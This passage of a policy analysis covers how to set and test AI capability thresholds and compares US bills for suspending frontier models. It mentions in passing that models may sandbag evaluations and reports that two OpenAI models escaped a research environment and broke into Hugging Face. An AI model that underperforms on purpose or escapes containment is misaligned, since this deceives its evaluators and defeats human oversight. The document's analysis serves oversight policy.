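After one success in ten runs, the lower end of the interval is about 0.0025. It is above zero after one success in any number of runs, so requiring the lower end to exceed zero adds nothing to requiring a single success, which could be luck.

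A single success shows that a model can complete the attack, but not whether it would succeed once in a hundred attempts or in half of them. GPT-5.5's two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The UK AI Security Institute first reported three complete attacks out of ten for Mythos Preview and later six out of ten. Even if the true rate had not changed, two sets of ten runs with nine successes between them would differ by at least that much over a third of the time.

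Missing a capable model is the more dangerous mistake. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten test runs (0.95^10). A criminal group that used it against 200 similar networks could expect to break into ten. With sixty runs, the chance of missing the model falls to about 5%.

Ten failures are weak evidence of safety. Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%, but ten failed runs out of ten show only that the rate is probably below about 26%. Evaluators would need 59 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that it is below 5%.

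Adding runs without changing the rule makes the rule stricter, so a developer would have a reason to test as little as the law allowed. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 10% chance of reaching the threshold in ten runs and a 45% chance in sixty. The table shows how often models with different true success rates would reach the threshold under four rules.

| Rule | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | True rate 20% |
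|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 runs | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| At least 2 successes in 10 runs | 0.4% | 9% | 62% |
| At least 1 success in 60 runs | 45% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| At least 3 successes in 120 runs | 12% | 94% | Nearly 100% |

Requiring a second success in ten runs protects against luck, but it would miss most models with a true success rate of 5%. A better approach is to decide which success rate is high enough to need safeguards and which is low enough to ignore, and then choose the number of runs. If those rates are 5% and 1%, the last rule in the table classifies models at either rate correctly most of the time. It would use up to 12 billion tokens, which would cost at most $120,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. That is little for a company that spends billions on computing.

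These error rates assume that the runs are independent and that the model performs as well as it can. Evaluators have to fix the number of runs in advance, because a developer who could repeat the whole test until the model failed would make the error rates meaningless. More runs do not help if a model detects the test and deliberately does badly, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI includes sandbagging in its Research Categories. Until evaluators can detect it reliably, a model's failure to complete the attack does not always show that it was unable to.

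### Measuring how fast AI improves

AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner and leave less time to prepare. It needs a different sort of threshold because it does not lead to one particular harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose one based on the rate of progress. Evaluators would choose a measure of AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend.

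OpenAI's framework already has a threshold that a test can check. One way for a model to reach the Critical level for self-improvement is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

These thresholds detect acceleration only after it has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best score on an index normally rises by 15 points a year and then starts to rise by 30. If each score has a typical error of two points, evaluators would need a gap of nearly six points above the old trend to be fairly confident that the change was real. That would take about four and a half months, during which AI would make nine months of progress at the old rate. If "several months" in OpenAI's threshold means three, AI would make even more progress, fifteen months' worth at 2024's pace, before the model reached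 the Critical level.

The baseline can also drift if evaluators recalculate the normal trend every year, because a doubled rate of progress one year would count as normal the next. Fixing the trend at a particular year prevents this, as it does for added harm. Evaluators would still have to separate the effect of AI assistance from the effects of larger data centres and bigger research teams, which also speed up progress.

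The choice of multiple already matters in practice. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A threshold of twice the speed would be close to taking effect, while one of five times would be far from it.

Researchers disagree about whether governments should set such limits, even when they take the danger seriously. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea. Almost all favoured measures that would make companies more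 transparent. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. The sample is too small to represent the field, and some of the researchers may have changed their minds after a year of rapid progress.

### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a legal limit on AI self-improvement that would not require anyone to measure acceleration. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. The speed limits are meant to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system builds its successor, which builds the next, without human involvement or understanding.

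The essay proposes a waiting period during which a developer could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models (quoted at length in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The developer could still use the new model for safety work (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

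The comparison is apt if building each generation of AI requires the previous one. In that case, a waiting period removes more of the acceleration as AI research gets faster. Suppose that AI assistance cuts the time needed to build a new model to 30 days. A developer could then complete about twelve generations a year without a waiting period, or three with a 90-day wait before each model could help build the next. If the building time fell to five days, the wait would reduce the number from 73 a year to just under four.

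In practice the effect would be smaller, because developers could keep using their older models during the wait. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

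Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if it stayed in place throughout. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations will be needed after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, which is little time to solve a safety problem, though Anthropic may still learn from the experiment whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research.

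A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of progress. An auditor needs to know when training finished, when the developer first used the model for research, and what the developer did with the model in between. Company records could show all three. But developers and auditors would argue about the exemption for safety work, because much work on making models reliable improves both safety and capability.

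A developer could exploit the phrase "significantly greater capabilities" by dividing one large advance into many small ones and arguing that none of them was significant. Ten upgrades that each improved performance by 5% would together improve it by 63%. To prevent this, the law could require each new model to be compared with the last one that completed a waiting period, rather than with the model immediately before it.

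Under the fifth part of Amodei's proposal, an agency would block the training or deployment of models that crossed capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, and that his essay proposes no threshold values. Lifland would instead cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap has the usual advantages of a rule on precursors, but it restricts harmless research as much as dangerous research. Capability thresholds target the danger more precisely, provided that before the next model arrives the agency can specify the test, the budget, the number of runs and the error rate it will accept.

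## Deciding who applies the rule, and how it is corrected or lifted

Once a model has crossed a threshold, someone has to decide whether to stop it, and someone else must be able to overrule that decision. In June 2026 the United States had no law that assigned either role for AI, but the Commerce Department ordered a stop to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At least two later proposals for a law are partly a reaction to that order.

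### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The department did not publish its order, so outsiders have had to infer its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely source. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly used these notices, called "is-informed" letters, to require licences for chip sales to particular buyers in China.

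The June order was much broader because it applied to every foreign national. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export law, because the department was controlling the mere use of a model. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the customer receives an answer, but the model stays on the company's servers. Congress probably did not have this kind of control in mind in 2018.

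The government did not publicly state a criterion, though according to Anthropic the order cited national security. If Just Security is right about the law, the legal test was a possible link to weapons of mass destruction. That test is an odd one to apply to a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, got the model to find and fix flaws in code. The department also did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Some observers suspected that the government was targeting the company. Nobody can prove this from the public record, but the secrecy also made it hard for the department to rebut.

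The controls lasted 18 days, and customers regained access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Americans also lost both models, as did the selected organisations using Mythos 5. The controls did diplomatic harm too. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that other governments were growing wary of Washington's apparent control over AI models used around the world, and that the Secretary of State had asked diplomats to counter such talk. The benefit was probably small if, as Anthropic claimed, rival models could do the same work.

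The suspension ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, but the department had not published any conditions for lifting it. Other developers therefore can't tell from this case what would get their own models suspended or released. Just Security urged the department to explain the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. Any such order should include at least these three explanations.

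### Five proposals for stopping a model

Five US proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give the government clearer powers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and the AI Kill Switch Act is another bipartisan House bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft by three senators, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers an earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

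| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The department must convince the judge, who owes its view no deference | The model runs until the judge rules | The judge rules first, and the loser could normally appeal |
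| FRONTIER Act | Present or impending risk of mass harm | The Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination at first, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Immediate | A hearing, then a federal court once there is a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The AI hides its abilities, evades shutdown or escapes control, or its conduct leads to 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
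| Senate draft | A model judged unsafe | The government, with the extent of its power still under discussion | Not settled | Not settled | Federal court |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 operations in training | The Energy Department runs the tests, and the law itself bars release by developers who don't take part | None, since nobody has to prove danger | Before release | Not reported |

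The FRONTIER Act works in two stages, starting with a provisional order from the Secretary of Commerce that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close. The developer has ten days to request a hearing and is entitled to a decision within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

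The weakest part of this procedure is the appeal. No court may review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary has issued a final one. An 18-day suspension like the one in June could therefore begin and end without a judge considering it. The hearing might not come in time either, and the Secretary can choose the officer who conducts it. A court can overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

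Under Anthropic's draft bill, the judge decides first. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes policy advocate Nathan Calvin calling the conditions an "absurdly high bar". The department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. According to Calvin, the draft also instructs the court to consider the harm a restriction would do to the developer and others, but has no such instruction about the harm of leaving the model running.

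Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered some of the criticism by writing that courts should act quickly and apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. thezvi quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone.

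A calculation with invented numbers shows when thezvi is right. Suppose suspending a model costs its users $20 million a day. If the warning is correct, each day of delay carries a 10% chance of $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. Immediate suspension is then worthwhile if the warning is more than 20% likely to be correct (20 ÷ 100). If millions of lives are at risk, a far smaller chance is enough. This makes the argument strongest for pathogens, but also lets an official use it to justify stopping almost anything.

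Under ARI's limit, an emergency order ends after 72 hours unless the government takes it to court, which is a sensible compromise. On the same numbers, a mistaken order would cost users $60 million if it ended after three days and $360 million if it lasted 18. If the government does go to court, the saving also depends on a quick ruling.

The Kill Switch Act would let the government act on much less harm than the other two bills would. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a closed research environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. thezvi points out that the incident fell far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under either of the other bills, Commerce could still argue that such a model might do far more harm next time, but it would have to prove this. Under the Kill Switch Act, the escape alone could be enough. The Act's trigger for hiding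 abilities is riskier, because evaluators can easily mistake a model's poor performance for deliberate underperformance.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would mainly give the government information about AI models, rather than power over their release. A developer would have to hand over its code, weights and training data on request, and would pay at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part in testing. But as Biometric Update describes the bill, taking part is enough, so a developer whose model tested badly could still release it unless another law prevented that.

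Congress had passed none of these proposals by 4 December 2026, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law. The November elections gave Democrats both houses from January, but President Trump, who opposes anything that might slow the industry, remains in office. Any bill that has not passed by the end of the old Congress, including the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, will lapse unless its sponsors reintroduce it in the new one.

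Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties and that Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for the Kill Switch Act. In September the Senate draft looked most likely to pass, and sources cited in Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) called it the only viable option before 2027. But Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl, reports that disagreements with Anthropic put the senators' agreement on hold. Anthropic's own bill was still an early, private draft two days after the elections, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

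### The argument over "imminent"

Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act require an imminent risk. Developers have good reason to want the word "imminent" in the law, because an official who has to point to a near danger cannot stop a model merely because its maker refused a contract. The worry is realistic. When the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record the government submitted to justify this as "slim".

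Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But in comments that thezvi quotes, he accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly. A president who disliked a particular company could abuse those powers most easily.

"Imminent" can describe either the risk or the harm. Suppose a public model starts giving novices reliable help with making a virus. The risk begins that day, but an attacker might need a year of laboratory work before causing harm. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the Secretary could probably act on the first day. Anthropic's draft, as CNA reports it, uses the phrase "foreseeable, imminent risk", which a judge might take to mean that the attack itself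 must be close. The government would then have to wait until the attacker had nearly finished, and might not find out in time.

Neither bill covers harms that build up slowly, because they are not imminent in any single year. Such harms leave time for public hearings, detailed rules and an ordinary appeal, so an emergency order would not suit them. A law leaves a gap when it provides no other way to address them. Bullock finds that the FRONTIER Act grants strong powers to write regulations, while Anthropic's draft grants almost none. But even the FRONTIER Act's regulations address only mass casualties or damage from a single incident, so gradual disempowerment falls outside both bills.

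Anthropic's earlier position was broader. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, the company wanted the government to be able to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". It listed four dangers: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research, which could amplify the other three. The October draft, as reported, lets a judge block a model only for the first three, and so omits automated research, the danger that most needs early action.

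A legislature can protect developers who haven't yet had a hearing, and still cover distant harms, by using two standards. It should require an imminent risk for any order that takes effect before the developer has had a hearing, but after a hearing it could allow an order based on a substantial risk, however far off the harm is.

### Evaluators whom the developer pays

Anthropic's draft relies on independent evaluators to identify risks. They would register with the Commerce Department, review each developer and its models periodically, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers would choose and pay the evaluators, which critics see as a conflict of interest, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Смерть 50 человек или миллиард убытков*. As a safeguard, the draft bars fees that depend on what the evaluator finds.

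That rule prevents the crudest form of corruption, but an evaluator who reports a serious problem may still lose next year's contract, even though it gets this year's agreed fee. Bullock argues that without government licences, evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome review. thezvi adds that the evaluator may be the government's only source inside the company, so a lenient one would leave the government with nothing to take to a judge.

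Suppose each evaluator has an 80% chance of spotting a dangerous fault. If an agency assigns one at random, that evaluator will miss the fault 20% of the time. If the developer can quietly try three and keep the most favourable result, the fault goes unreported whenever at least one of them misses it, which happens 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³) if they work independently. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent such "evaluator shopping".

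The FRONTIER Act applies the same fee rule to the annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. For the largest developers, it adds verification organisations licensed by the government, which must report at least every six months. An organisation can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected and it failed to report the problem. But the bill shields these organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful. The largest developers also still choose their own verifier. It would be better for the regulator to assign evaluators for fixed terms and pay them from a levy on all developers.

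Only the developer can contest a decision under the FRONTIER Act. A verification organisation that finds an imminent danger must refer it to the Secretary, but the Secretary doesn't have to respond. Nobody can appeal against a failure to act. Requiring written reasons within a few days would at least create a record that Congress could examine.

States could also act when federal officials do not. thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to halt testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place. Calvin reads Anthropic's draft as preventing states from enforcing such orders. Cimino has promised to clarify the states' role, including in regulating whether a company can shut down a model. Giving several authorities the power to restrict a model would make it harder for one captured agency to leave a dangerous model running, but they could also issue conflicting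 orders to the same company.

### When thresholds loosen or bans linger

A proposal to raise a threshold just as a model approaches it is a warning sign that the threshold is failing. OpenAI, for example, rewrote its safety framework as its models reached the old limits, though the revision may turn out to be an improvement. Another warning sign is that serious incidents keep happening while no model crosses the threshold.

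A law can also make its own rule hard to correct. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials can raise the amounts of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer within the rules, but they cannot lower them. Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given ability, so officials would need to lower the computing threshold to keep covering the same abilities. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would allow a new definition only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That would prevent an agency from quietly loosening the rule, but it would also make tightening slow.

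Tightening a threshold should be faster than loosening it. A regulator could tighten one immediately, subject to appeal, but loosen it only after publishing measurements from someone with no stake in the result. No change should benefit a model already being tested. Regular reviews also help. Anthropic's full framework recommends reviewing at least once a year which developers the rules cover.

A rule that is easy to tighten and hard to loosen may stay in force after the reason for it is gone. During the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, even though foreign companies were selling similar products. It dropped most of the controls in 2000. Fifteen years later, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak keys that companies had created to comply, which left their users open to attack. A similar warning sign for a ban on an AI capability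 is that criminals can get the capability elsewhere and only people who obey the law go without it.

With an expiry date, someone has to justify the rule again to keep it. The FRONTIER Act's final orders lapse after 90 days, and the Hawley and Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But a rule that people still need can also lapse because an official misses a deadline. That mistake is tolerable for most cyber capabilities, because the regulator can issue a new order. A ban on help with pathogens should continue until a review has taken place, because a release of the weights during a lapse would be permanent.

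### Development abroad and exemptions at home

Developers may respond to a strict rule by moving abroad. The first signs would be new training sites in other countries, senior researchers leaving, or foreign models catching up with the restricted ones. A government can reduce the incentive to move by applying its rule to every company that sells in its market, wherever it trains its models. The FRONTIER Act does roughly this by covering developers that operate in "interstate or foreign commerce". The Act can't reach a company willing to give up American customers, so an international agreement would have to cover those companies.

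Customers can switch suppliers more easily than laboratories can relocate. The June order cut off foreign users of American models, which gave them a reason to buy elsewhere without making the other suppliers any safer. An independent body could regularly test the best models outside the rule's reach and publish how far they trail the restricted ones. If the gap closes, the regulator would know that the restriction prevents less harm than it once did. Developers should not be able to supply this evidence, because every company has an interest in claiming that its rivals have caught up.

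Exemptions for governments are the most serious flaw for anyone worried about lock-in. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A government that wants to identify its opponents can pass a law allowing it to do so, and the Secretary of Commerce, who serves the president, could not treat this as a catastrophic risk. Officials could even make things worse by using the power to stop models to pressure companies that refuse to help with surveillance.

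This failure is hard to see from outside because the exempt systems are usually secret. Some signs are visible, such as a growing number of contracts that auditors are not allowed to examine. A legislature could require each exemption to name a particular system and expire after a year. It could also assign a committee that includes opposition members to review each one. Citizens should be able to challenge the surveillance in court without proving that the system monitored them, since secrecy makes this almost impossible to prove.

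Officials can also use competing legal powers to get around the rule. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only lawful way to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could avoid it by giving a different reason, such as a lesser threat to national security. CNA reports that Anthropic's draft would bar every other department from suspending a model, yet Cimino says the draft would not replace export controls. Unless the final text resolves this, the government could issue the June order again.

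### A condition for lifting an order

The FRONTIER Act requires every emergency order to state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets them. Suppose such an order had applied in June, and that the concern was a jailbreak that made Fable 5 write working exploits dangerous enough to meet the bill's definition. Its conditions might read:

1. The department will lift this order when an evaluator of its choosing has made 300 attempts to obtain a working exploit, using the reported jailbreak and variations that the developer has not seen, and none has succeeded.
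2. The department will also lift the order if a model that no American authority can withdraw does at least as well on the same tasks.
3. After a failed test, the developer may apply again only if it has changed its safeguards.
4. Vetted defenders may use the model while the order is in force.
5. The order lapses after 90 days unless the department makes a new finding.

If the jailbreak still worked 1% of the time, the model would have a 5% chance of passing (0.99^300). If it worked 0.1% of the time, the model would have a 74% chance, so a developer with good safeguards would fail about one test in four and lose some time. The third condition matters because a developer that could keep repeating the test would have a 22% chance of passing at least once in five tries, even if the jailbreak worked 1% of the time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, whereas a real attacker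 would keep using whichever variation worked best. Someone who tried a jailbreak with a 1% success rate 100 times would also have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer would still need to monitor accounts.

The second condition exists because, once it is met, the order would prevent little harm. It does not count models that the government could withdraw, and a baseline for added harm should not count them either.

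This procedure might not have ended the June suspension sooner. If Anthropic had taken five days to improve its safeguards, the evaluator had taken five days to test them, and the department had used the full 14 days the bill allows for a decision, the order would have lasted 24 days instead of 18. But vetted defenders would have kept their access, and every other developer would have learned how to avoid a similar order.

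Only the legislature should be able to lift a ban on identifying political opponents across a whole population, and its vote should take effect after the next election, so that the government asking for the power cannot be sure of being the one to use it. A technical test would be useless or even harmful as a condition for lifting this ban, because a more accurate system is more dangerous.
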